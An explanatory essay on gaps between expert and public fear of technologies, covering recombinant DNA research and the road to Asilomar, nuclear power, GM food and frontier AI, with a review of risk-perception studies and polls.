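# When Experts Fear a Technology More Than the Public Does

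## The question and the four technologies

Experts and the public often disagree about how dangerous a technology is. This difference is an expert-public gap, and its direction depends on which group is more fearful. Genetics has produced gaps in both directions, although the more familiar kind has a worried public and calm specialists. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In the late 1990s shoppers in Britain and other European countries refused food from crops altered with the same technique, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genetically modified crops* judged all such food then on sale in Britain safe to eat.

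Caution is expert-led when the people who work on a technology are the first to demand restrictions on it, and public-led when citizens, consumers or campaigners demand restrictions while most experts think the risk is small. Gene splicing in the 1970s is the standard case of expert-led caution, and nuclear power and genetically modified food are the usual cases of public-led caution. Artificial intelligence looks at first like a repeat of gene splicing, because some prominent researchers have called for limits on their own field. The labels refer to who asked for restrictions first, not to who was right. Caution can be expert-led even if experts on the whole are no more fearful than the public, because a small group of well-placed specialists is enough to raise an alarm. The larger question is whether the rules that follow, and people's willingness to accept them, depend on which side became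 alarmed first.

### Four technologies

Recombinant DNA, popularly called "gene splicing", is DNA that a scientist has assembled from the DNA of different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA and leave ends that readily join to other fragments. A biologist can use them to attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and then put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Much of the worry came from the choice of bacterium. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) pointed out in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that *E. coli* commonly lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A plasmid carrying genes for antibiotic resistance, for a toxin or from a cancer-causing virus might therefore spread through a population.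 Berg and colleagues wrote that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data on the hazards existed.

Nuclear fission power is a generation older. A reactor splits the nuclei of heavy atoms, usually uranium, and the heat makes steam that drives turbines. Fission also leaves radioactive waste, some of it dangerous for thousands of years. People fear an accident that scatters this material, slow leaks from plants and waste stores, the cancers that might follow, and the diversion of plutonium to weapons. Several of these fears apply to Sellafield, formerly Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne recounts in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that the site began producing weapons-grade plutonium in the early 1950s and later took on commercial reprocessing of spent fuel. In 1957 one of its reactors caught fire and spread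 radioactive iodine and caesium over the Lake District, the worst reactor accident before Chernobyl in 1986.

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from crops, animals or microbes whose DNA scientists have changed by recombinant DNA methods. The WHO's *Food, genetically modified* (2014) gives "recombinant DNA technology" as another name for the field. Conventional breeders cross whole organisms, whereas genetic engineers can move single chosen genes, even between unrelated species. One concern about the food is similar to what biologists feared in 1974. Resistance genes, which engineers have used as markers to show that a modification has worked, might pass from the food to bacteria in the eater's gut. *Frequently asked questions on genetically modified foods* (2014) rates this as unlikely but still encourages methods that avoid such genes. People also fear that modified genes will spread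 to wild plants or neighbouring crops. Some objections have little to do with health. The FAO's *Biotechnology, GMO and GM foods* lists the monopolisation of seeds alongside safety among consumers' concerns.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies train them on vast quantities of text and other data, and the models can converse, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The feared harms are more varied than in the other three cases. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 which one thing worried them most, and sorted the answers into some fifty categories. These include criminal use, false information, lost jobs, biased decisions, the power of a few firms, and existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent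 loss of human control. In 1974, biologists feared that an organism would escape from a laboratory, and the natural remedy was better containment. Containment would not address many of the worries about AI, because they concern what its owners and users will do with a product that works as intended.

### Which experts, which public

An expert is someone whose training and work give them specialist knowledge of a technology or its hazards. This includes people with quite different jobs.

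Some experts build the technology, as did several signers of the 1974 letter, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had recently put new plasmids into bacteria. Builders know how the technology works and usually want it to succeed, but they may know little about containing what they make. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many of those handling viruses and recombinant molecules by the early 1970s were biochemists, who thought of the organisms as chemical reagents and were not used to a microbiologist's safety routines. Builders also tend to notice unresolved problems. O'Donovan and colleagues draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for the idea that those closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. They also compared researchers in universities, firms and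 the public sector, expecting employers' incentives to affect what people worried about.

Other experts assess risks. In Britain, the Advisory Committee on Novel Foods and Processes did this for new foods. Its members came from universities and research institutes, with a consumer representative and an ethical adviser. Derek Burke, who chaired the committee for nine years, explained in *'Frankenstein' foods* (1999) that it compared each new food with existing foods to see whether it was "substantially equivalent", and sent any food that was not to toxicologists. Whether a food is substantially equivalent is a well-defined question with a scientific answer, but it leaves out whether anyone wants the food and who profits from it.

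Regulators decide what to allow and enforce those decisions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research on recombinant DNA, issued guidelines for it in 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. The NIH was therefore both funder and regulator, and such overlaps are common. Paul Berg, whose own experiments had prompted some of the first worries, led the call for restraint. Burke said his committee regulated GM food, though its job was to advise the government. Claims about what experts think therefore need to specify which experts and what they stand to lose.

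"The public" here means everyone without specialist knowledge of the technology in question, so a reactor physicist is a member of the public when the subject is modified maize. Most of these people give a new technology little thought most of the time. Campaigners are a much smaller group who think about it a great deal and try to get others to do the same. People who live near a site are another group, because the hazard and often the jobs are nearby.

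*The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study for the British Parliament, offers a useful way to distinguish the majority from the campaigners. It treats campaign groups, industry and scientific bodies as organised actors that compete for media attention. The resulting coverage may or may not "resonate" with wider concerns. If it does not, coverage stays low and little happens; if it does, coverage and public opinion reinforce each other. A loud campaign therefore does not prove that most people are afraid, nor does their silence prove that they approve. Opinion polls cannot fully establish what the majority thinks, because many respondents may never have considered the matter until the interviewer raised it.

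The Cumbrian hill sheep farmers whom Wynne interviewed were members of the public who lived near the technology. The Sellafield nuclear site is by far the area's biggest employer, with a regular workforce of about five thousand, and many of the farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked there. They had also lived through its accidents and leaks. They were neither campaigners nor unaware of the technology, and on some subjects, such as the behaviour of hill sheep, they were the specialists.

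### Trust and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on experts, companies or regulators without checking them. Legitimacy is the acceptance that the right people made a rule in the right way, and it must be shared by some people who dislike the rule.

Legitimacy and trust do not always go together. Suppose a town council holds open hearings and votes to allow a nuclear plant, provided that the operator publishes its radiation readings. A resident who opposed the plant may accept the decision as legitimate because it was the council's to make, yet buy her own Geiger counter because she does not trust the operator. If a panel of physicists had instead chosen the site in private, her neighbour might trust every figure they gave him but still consider the decision illegitimate because nobody had authorised them to make it.

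Burke defended the approvals of GM food mostly by defending the procedure. He said that committee members were unpaid, that he had no contact with food companies, that ministers applied no pressure, and that the minutes were on the web. These are good reasons to regard the committee's decisions as legitimate, but they do less to reassure a shopper who doubts the science, and nothing to reassure one who feels that nobody asked her. Burke saw part of this problem and proposed opening up the process further to rebuild confidence.

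Obedience is poor evidence of either quality. After rain deposited Chernobyl fallout on the Cumbrian hills, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. The farmers lived under the restrictions for years, though Wynne found that many of them accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to end hill farming.

### Two explanations of public fear

The deficit model is the view that public fear comes from ignorance and that information will remove it. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) describes a version in which the science is settled and clear to the experts, and the only remaining task is to explain it. Nerlich (2017) identifies a 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne as one of the earliest criticisms of the model. They objected to the habit of treating public understanding as a problem of getting people to take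 in the contents of science.

Even when scientists criticise themselves, they can still treat the problem as missing information. When the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported on GM crops in 1998, Mike Gale, a member of its working group, complained in Times Higher Education's *Call for genetic food watchdog* (1998) of "the arrogance of scientists in not informing the public". Robert Shapiro, then head of the biotechnology company Monsanto, gave a different explanation at a gathering Greenpeace had organised in London. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically modified food debate* quotes him as saying, "Too often we forgot to listen." He also admitted that the company's confidence had come across as condescension.

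Shapiro's remark fits the main rival to the deficit model, the view that lay people weigh things that experts leave out, such as consent, fairness and who is in control. Rayner and Cantor (1987), in *How Fair Is Safe Enough?*, gave an early and sharp version of this view, the "fairness hypothesis". They rejected the idea that specialists first establish the facts about a risk and society then decides what to make of them. In their account, a dispute over technology is from the start about how people gave their consent, who is liable if things go wrong and which institutions deserve trust. Two technologies with the same chance of killing someone can therefore be unequally acceptable without anyone having made a mistake. Rayner and Cantor supported this with only a pilot study, on new nuclear technologies, so it is mainly an argument.

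After Chernobyl, scientists first told the sheep farmers Wynne studied that the fallout would have no effect. The ban followed six weeks later, on 20 June 1986, with assurances that it would last about three weeks, but it became indefinite. The scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would bind to the soil and so contaminate the lambs only once. That is true of the alkaline clays their model was based on, but caesium stays mobile in the acid peat of the hills, so the grass took it up again and the sheep went on eating it. The farmers also warned that one experiment would fail because hill sheep lose condition when fenced in. The researchers ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason.

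Here the experts lacked some of the relevant knowledge, and a leaflet explaining the official view would have spread an error. Wynne concludes that when people judge a statement about risk, they also judge the institution making it, including its past conduct. The farmers remembered the secrecy around the 1957 fire. His evidence comes from interviews in one community, which was unusual in being near the nuclear site where the fire happened. The interviews show that distrust can be reasonable, but not how often it is.

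The two views call for different remedies. If the deficit model is right, clear facts should calm people. If its rival is right, facts from a distrusted source will do little, and labeling products, settling who is liable or giving people a say will help more. Both views have some support. The National Academies committee wrote that the deficit model frequently fails because people bring values as well as facts to a decision. But in *Science in society*, Sturgis and Allum (2004) tested both kinds of explanation on the same survey data and found that knowledge clearly does matter to attitudes, though in a more complicated way than the simple model implies. The dispute has also become mixed up with one about method. Bauer et al. (2007) describe critics who believe that survey research itself presumes a deficient public and serves its sponsors. That seems too hasty, since a questionnaire can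 ask about fairness or distrust as easily as it can test knowledge.

Cases where experts worry first challenge the deficit model in a different way. If knowledge removes fear, the people who know most should fear least, but in 1974 leading biologists in the field raised the alarm. A defender of the model could fairly reply that the biologists, by their own account, also had a knowledge deficit, because nobody had yet measured the hazards. The rival view explains less here, because the biologists were mainly asking whether the experiments could make people ill.

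### Gaps that change direction

The gap between expert and public fear of a technology can change over time. According to the National Library of Medicine, experience had persuaded researchers within a few years of the 1976 guidelines that the dangers of recombinant DNA were minimal. The public's view of its products changed too. Durant and Lindsey report that before 1996 British consumers took fairly well to GM tomato purée and to cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast, although some campaigners objected. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* says the purée was sold beside the ordinary kind, clearly labelled and about 18% cheaper. Its buyers had information, a choice and a benefit, so its early success could support either explanation of public fear. There had also not yet been a national controversy. Surveys of British attitudes to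 GM food in 1995 and 1999 would give different results, and both could be accurate.

For AI, even whether experts currently fear the technology more than the public does is in dispute, because surveys of researchers reach different groups and word the question differently. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain and divided the field is.

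## How expert and public fear are measured

Researchers compare expert and public fear in two main ways. They can ask both groups the same question about one technology, as pollsters do, and compare the percentages, or they can run a psychometric study, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales. A poll shows how many people worry about GM food, while a psychometric study shows whether they worry about it more than about handguns or swimming, and which qualities of a hazard go with a high rating. The familiar idea that experts count deaths while the public reacts to dread comes from psychometric studies, especially one small study of the late 1970s.

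### Rating thirty hazards

For *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein gave four groups of people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, swimming, spray cans and nuclear power. Three of the groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation; university students; and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community service. The fourth was a mixed group of 15 experts.

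Each person considered the risk of dying from each item across American society as a whole. They put the items in order from least to most risky, gave the least risky one a 10, and rated the others against it, so a rating of 200 meant that an item was 20 times as risky as the least risky one. The researchers urged people to check the numbers against each other and adjust them until they seemed right.

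The next step was to take the geometric mean of each group's ratings for each item, which means multiplying the ratings together and taking the root that matches the number of people. An ordinary average would let one extravagant answer swamp the rest. If three people rate an item 20, 50 and 4,000, the ordinary average is about 1,357 but the geometric mean is about 159. Sorting the 30 means from highest to lowest then gives each group's ranking, with 1 for the riskiest item. Slovic reprinted the rankings in the journal *Science* in 1987, and two of the rows go in opposite directions:

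| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts were much less worried than the lay groups about nuclear power and more worried about X-rays. They also ranked electric power, surgery and swimming as riskier than the lay groups did, and police work and mountain climbing as less risky. Among the lay groups, the Active Club ranked nuclear power only eighth in risk and thought pesticides and spray cans much safer than the other two did. But all three considered motorcycles, cars and handguns highly risky, and vaccinations and power mowers fairly safe.

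Ranks are easier to compare between groups than the ratings behind them. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report that the experts rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than any of the lay groups did. But each rating is a multiple of whatever the person considered least risky, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean greater fear. Suppose an expert thinks vaccinations kill 10 people a year and cars kill 50,000, while a student thinks vaccinations kill 1,000 and cars kill 50,000. Both rate vaccinations, their least risky item, at 10. The expert then rates cars at 50,000 and the student rates them at 500, although they agree on how many people cars kill. Ranks avoid this problem, but moving one item up the list pushes others down, so a ranking cannot show which group is more fearful overall.

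### Deaths, disasters and dread

To explain the rankings, the researchers collected the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. They then calculated the correlation between each group's ratings and those estimates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League of Women Voters, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Slovic and his co-authors concluded that the experts equated an activity's risk with the number of people it kills each year.

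Lay people may have scored lower partly because they did not know the death tolls. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an earlier study in which students and League members estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They generally knew which causes were common, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 15 times as many.

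Lay people were also thinking about disastrous years. *Rating the Risks* asked them how many times more deaths each item would cause in a disastrous year than in an ordinary one, and multiplied each answer by that person's own estimate for an ordinary year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had concluded that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause only 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident in any one year, with 100 reactors running, at about two million to one.

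These figures do not measure quite the same thing, because prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, which some respondents may have been counting. The official estimate was also less certain than it appeared. In 1978 a committee reviewing the Reactor Safety Study for the Commission wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. Lay people probably did expect far more deaths than most nuclear specialists, but we cannot tell from the gap between the two estimates how wrong the lay people were.

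Fear of disaster could explain much or all of the nuclear result, but it matters little for most of the other items, such as swimming or power mowers. So the researchers also asked all four groups to rate the 30 items on nine qualities: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale.

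The experts' average ratings on these scales were much like everyone else's. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. But their risk judgments were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, whereas the researchers could predict the students' and League members' judgments very accurately (a correlation of 0.95) from estimated deaths in a normal year, the disaster multiplier, dread and deadliness.

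The nine qualities overlap. For example, people tend to see the hazards they face voluntarily as familiar and controllable. The last step was a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that account for many overlapping ratings. Two dimensions were enough for each of the four groups, and psychologists now usually call them dread and unknown risk. A hazard is high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. It is high on unknown risk if it seems new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. When all the hazards are plotted on these two dimensions, nuclear power is high on both.

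X-rays sit well away from that corner, although they too expose people to radiation. People considered them more voluntary, more familiar and less catastrophic than nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues suggest that nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons may explain the difference. If so, the association would also help explain the lay ranks. Experts ranked X-rays high because their ratings generally followed estimated deaths.

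Experts leave dread out because risk assessors commonly define a risk as an expected number of deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of a reactor meltdown that kills 50,000 people and has a probability of one in 100 million per reactor per year. The expected toll is 0.0005 deaths per reactor per year, or one death every 2,000 years of running a reactor. That is only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents, so on this definition the worst accident hardly matters. Someone who objects to any technology that could kill 50,000 people at once can accept all these numbers and still disagree with the conclusion.

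### Asking about one technology

Opinion polls don't use multiples or factor analysis, and they reach far more people. For Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015), interviewers telephoned a representative sample of 2,002 American adults in August 2014. Over the following two months, 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the world's largest general scientific society, answered many of the same questions online.

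The question about food was "Do you think it is generally safe or unsafe to eat genetically modified foods?" Among the public, 37% said safe and 57% unsafe, compared with 88% and 11% of the scientists. The gap of 51 percentage points in "safe" answers was the largest on any of the 13 issues the pollsters compared. Two-thirds of the public thought that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. People who believe that have a reason to discount a scientific consensus, even if they know about it.

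On nuclear power, the pollsters asked whether people favoured or opposed building more plants to generate electricity. Among the public, 45% were in favour and 51% against, compared with 65% and 33% of the scientists. In 2009, 51% of the public and 70% of scientists had been in favour, so support had fallen in both groups while the gap between them had barely changed. But the question was about policy, so a respondent might think reactors perfectly safe and still oppose new ones because of the cost, or think them dangerous but favour them over coal.

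The scientists in 2014 were more cautious than the public on some issues. Only 32% of them wanted more offshore drilling, compared with 52% of the public, and 82% expected population growth to strain resources, compared with 59%. The 15 experts in the 1970s had likewise been more worried than the public about some things and less worried about others.

The 3,748 people in the AAAS sample were not chosen for expertise in food or reactors. Anyone can join the AAAS, and half of the respondents worked in biology or medicine, 8% in physics or astronomy and 7% in engineering, so many were lay people on at least one of the two questions. Fewer than one in five of the members invited took part. The scientists also differed from the public sample in sex and education. Men made up 71% of the scientists, and in the public sample 47% of men called GM food safe, against 28% of women. If the public sample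 had contained the same share of men as the scientists' sample, about 41% would have called GM food safe instead of 37%. Education made a bigger difference, but even among college graduates the figure was only 49%. Sex and education therefore account for less than half of the gap between the two samples.

A survey of ecological risks found no significant difference between expert and public scores for genetically modified organisms. The survey, part of M. W. Slimak's 2003 doctoral research, had 291 members of the public and 148 risk experts score 24 risks, and both groups put modified organisms 23rd. Project Learning Tree reprinted the results in a classroom exercise, *Things Aren't Always What They Seem*. Pew asked about eating modified organisms, whereas this survey asked about harm to nature and included 23 other threats. Either difference could shrink a large gap between experts and the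 public.

### Two answers about nanotechnology

Two 2007 studies of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, had apparently opposite findings. In Switzerland, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues reported in *Risks and nanotechnology* that the public was more concerned than experts and industry. In the United States, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues found in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* that scientists were more worried than the public about two subjects.

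The Swiss researchers questioned 375 lay people, chosen to fill quotas, and 46 experts who happened to be available. In the larger American study, Scheufele and colleagues chose their experts more carefully. They used more than 90,000 nanotechnology publications to identify the roughly 1,000 most-cited American scientists. They received 363 replies by post, and interviewers asked 1,015 adults identically worded questions by telephone.

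The survey asked about seven possible harms. The public was more worried than the scientists about five: loss of privacy, terrorist use, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried about new health problems and more pollution. They were also more optimistic about benefits such as better treatment of disease, so general pessimism does not explain their greater worry about those two harms.

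Scheufele and colleagues explain the two exceptions by where the discussion was happening. Scientists and officials had been arguing for some time about how little research existed on the toxic effects of tiny particles, and campaign groups had been lobbying regulators, but the press had paid little attention. This explanation is plausible, but a survey at a single moment cannot confirm it. The Swiss and American results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the American public was also more worried than the experts on most questions. The reversal appears only when researchers ask about particular harms, so a single question about how risky nanotechnology is would probably have missed it.

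### How much the early studies prove

Psychologists widely accepted the claim that experts and the public judge risk differently, but few researchers checked it. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies comparing the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Apart from the original 15 experts, the studies covered toxicologists, computer scientists, nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists, safety managers in oil and gas, political risk analysts, and scientists in general. In most of the studies, experts saw less risk than lay people. The exceptions were the oil and gas managers, whose views resembled the public's, and the political risk analysts, whose ratings of countries closely matched those of undergraduates.

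The objection about accuracy is hard to answer. According to Wright and colleagues, the belief that experts are more accurate rested on a single study of 15 people, and nobody could be an expert on mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans at once. The comparison may also have been unfair to the lay groups, because the researchers asked everyone to judge "risk" and then scored the answers against death rates without making that standard clear. People who took "risk" to include consent and control were bound to score badly.

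*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) later removed that ambiguity by asking life underwriters, who assess the risks of people applying for life insurance, and university students directly how often various conditions kill. The underwriters did only slightly better. Both groups put the causes of death in roughly the right order, overestimated the chance of dying from them, and underestimated how much more deadly some were than others.

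According to Wright and colleagues, experts become good judges of probability only when the task resembles their daily work and they regularly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback, and their probabilities are excellent. Underwriters may wait 20 years for it, and experts judging the risk of major nuclear accidents may never get any. Expert confidence is therefore a poor guide in the cases that worry the public most. In one test that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

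Rowe and Wright's other objection is that expert samples differ from the public in sex, age, education and social position, all of which affect how people judge risk. No study in their review had matched its groups on these characteristics. A Dutch comparison of expert and lay views on the millennium bug, the feared computer failure of January 2000, had this problem. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) note in *Aviation Risk Perception* that 93% of its experts were men, compared with 63% of its lay respondents, and that the experts were on average ten years younger and much better educated.

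This casts more doubt on explanations for the disagreement than on its existence. If toxicologists worry less than the public because more of them are men, the two groups still disagree, but that would undermine the deficit model, because knowledge of toxicology would not explain the difference.

Other research suggests that experts' jobs affect their judgments of risk as much as their knowledge does. In *Intuitive toxicology* (1992), Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and found large differences between them and the public, as well as differences between toxicologists working in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided on whether animal tests can predict a chemical's effect on people, a basic question in their field. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), the Swedish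 psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that experts see risks much as the public does, in pattern and in level, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. According to CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, one of his earlier studies found that specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low, but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. They understood radiation in both cases, but their field was responsible only for nuclear technology. The result does not show whether responsibility makes people complacent or gives them better information about their own safeguards.

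Sjöberg also criticised the psychometric method. He argued that the qualities it measures leave most of the variation in people's risk judgments unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers had not measured dread properly. His first claim is compatible with the correlation of 0.95, which describes how well a group's average ratings predict its average risk judgments across 30 hazards. Averaging hides the differences between individuals, so dread can explain why Americans as a group fear nuclear power more than power mowers without explaining why some Americans fear nuclear power and others don't.

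### What a fair comparison needs

Thomson and colleagues compared two closely matched groups, 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots with an average of 2,412 flying hours and 28 trainees with an average of 55. All were men who had attended the same military academy. Each rated the riskiness of 13 incidents, such as a bird strike or a hydraulic failure, from 0 to 100. The trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five of the incidents, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the other eight. For electrical failure, the trainees' average was 50 and the pilots' was 30. The pilots' ratings also followed the true relative frequency of the incidents more closely. The pilots were about eleven years older, so the match was not perfect, but experience probably reduced their fear and improved their judgment. However, pilots receive detailed reports on every accident, and the trainees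 were already learning to fly, so the study is weak evidence about how the fears of, for example, a plant geneticist and a shopper differ.

To compare expert and public fear of a disputed technology, researchers first need a defined list of experts to draw from, as Scheufele and colleagues had. They should record who employs each expert, since a reactor designer and a reactor inspector may answer differently. Experts and the public should then answer identically worded questions at about the same time. The questions should name particular harms, and should ask how many people the technology is likely to kill separately from how acceptable it is and whether the respondent wants more of it. Otherwise, someone who expects few deaths but objects to having had no choice could be mistaken for someone who is bad at estimating deaths.

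Whether to adjust for sex, age and education depends on what the comparison is for. Researchers testing whether knowledge reduces fear have to adjust, or they will mix up the effect of knowledge with the effects of other differences between experts and the public. But a government that wants to know how its citizens will receive a decision by its scientific advisers should use the unadjusted figures, because they describe the advisers and citizens it actually has.

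## How biologists came to fear their own experiments, 1971 to 1974

No survey recorded biologists' opinions when they began to worry about gene splicing, but interviews, letters and meeting records show who worried first and whom they told. In June 1971, an experiment that nobody had yet done raised the first alarm about laboratory safety.

### A telephone call about a monkey virus

Janet Mertz was a graduate student in Paul Berg's biochemistry laboratory at Stanford University. Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry foreign genes into animal cells. For her part of the work, Mertz planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and put the result into *E. coli*. The bacteria would copy the viral genes as they multiplied, so that she could study how the genes cause tumours.

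The monkey virus SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a culture dish look like cancer cells. It had also accidentally reached a great many people through the first polio vaccine. Manufacturers had grown the poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, and researchers later discovered that some batches contained SV40. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH in the later 1970s and knew many of the people involved, reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to SV40 in many of the people vaccinated.

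In June 1971 Mertz took a three-week course on animal viruses and cell culture at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Berg had recommended her for it because she had little experience with animal cells. During a discussion of safety she described her plan, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack, who taught the course, wanted it stopped at once. He telephoned Berg on 28 June and argued that because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread those genes from person to person.

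Berg at first saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). But he asked other scientists, and some felt he should not go ahead until biologists knew more. He visited virologists at the NIH who worked in a building dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases during their research. He also consulted the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had joined discussions about biological weapons. By the winter of 1971 he had decided not to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine, he decided this because he could not say for sure that he and his staff were safe.

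Mertz gave up the experiment for a different reason. She had not seriously considered the hazard Pollack described, but she already had doubts about genetic engineering. In 1969 two Harvard biologists, Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith, had isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about the manipulation of human heredity. Mertz had then taken a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed the medical, eugenic and military uses of such techniques. She came to believe that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefited it. In 1972 she helped show that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, which made splicing much easier. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put her new SV40 molecules into bacteria, and she replied that she had sterilised them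 instead.

Measuring the hazard could in principle have removed Berg's reason, but not Mertz's. The letter Berg and his colleagues published in 1974 dealt only with the hazard.

### Hybrid viruses and the first Asilomar meeting

Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, worried about viruses that already existed. He worked on hybrids of SV40 and adenoviruses, which cause respiratory infections. Most such hybrids could not reproduce on their own, but his could. That made them valuable for studying how SV40 causes tumours, but also more worrying, because an infected person might spread them.

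In August 1971 Lewis presented his work at Cold Spring Harbor. Afterwards James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the laboratory's new director, whom Lewis did not recognise, complained that Lewis had not shared his viruses and listed ways of forcing him to do so. Lewis explained that he first wanted recipients to acknowledge the possible hazards and follow certain precautions. He sent samples the next month, but also pressed his superiors to require a written agreement from anyone who received such viruses. Some of his NIH colleagues thought he was too worried. According to Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, the director of Lewis's institute eventually agreed that he should limit distribution.

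Berg had asked Pollack to help organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, met in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The evidence they reviewed was mostly reassuring. They found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in people, and the available data on several million recipients of contaminated polio vaccine showed no change in cancer rates. Lewis told Fredrickson that he and others had left "less concerned" about laboratory viruses.

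Berg still argued for caution. Without it, he said, biologists would be playing Russian roulette with their own health and with the welfare of people who knew less and depended on their judgment. Francis Black of Yale answered such concerns by arguing that safety measures would use up money and delay a cure for cancer. He suggested that even if five or ten people died, that might be a small loss compared with the lives saved.

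Black weighed expected deaths, as the experts in the psychometric studies seemed to do, while Berg objected to scientists imposing a risk on people who had not agreed to it. Lack of consent is one of the qualities that make up dread, which supposedly affects lay people's judgments of risk but not experts'.

### From a private pause to a public one

Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory, and Yi argues that it gave other researchers an opportunity. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco avoided tumour viruses. In March 1973 they joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, and found that the bacteria copied it.

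Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until they published it, but Boyer described it in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal annual meeting of specialists. Somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Later that day two researchers from Cambridge, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. Only half a day remained. The next morning, within about half an hour, the participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee, and agreed to publish their request.

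Singer and Söll's letter appeared in *Science* that September. They wrote that the new molecules might help solve problems of human health, but that some might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Recombinant DNA* notes that they acknowledged nobody had established a specific hazard. Singer suggested Berg as head of the new committee, and the academy's president, Philip Handler, appointed him.

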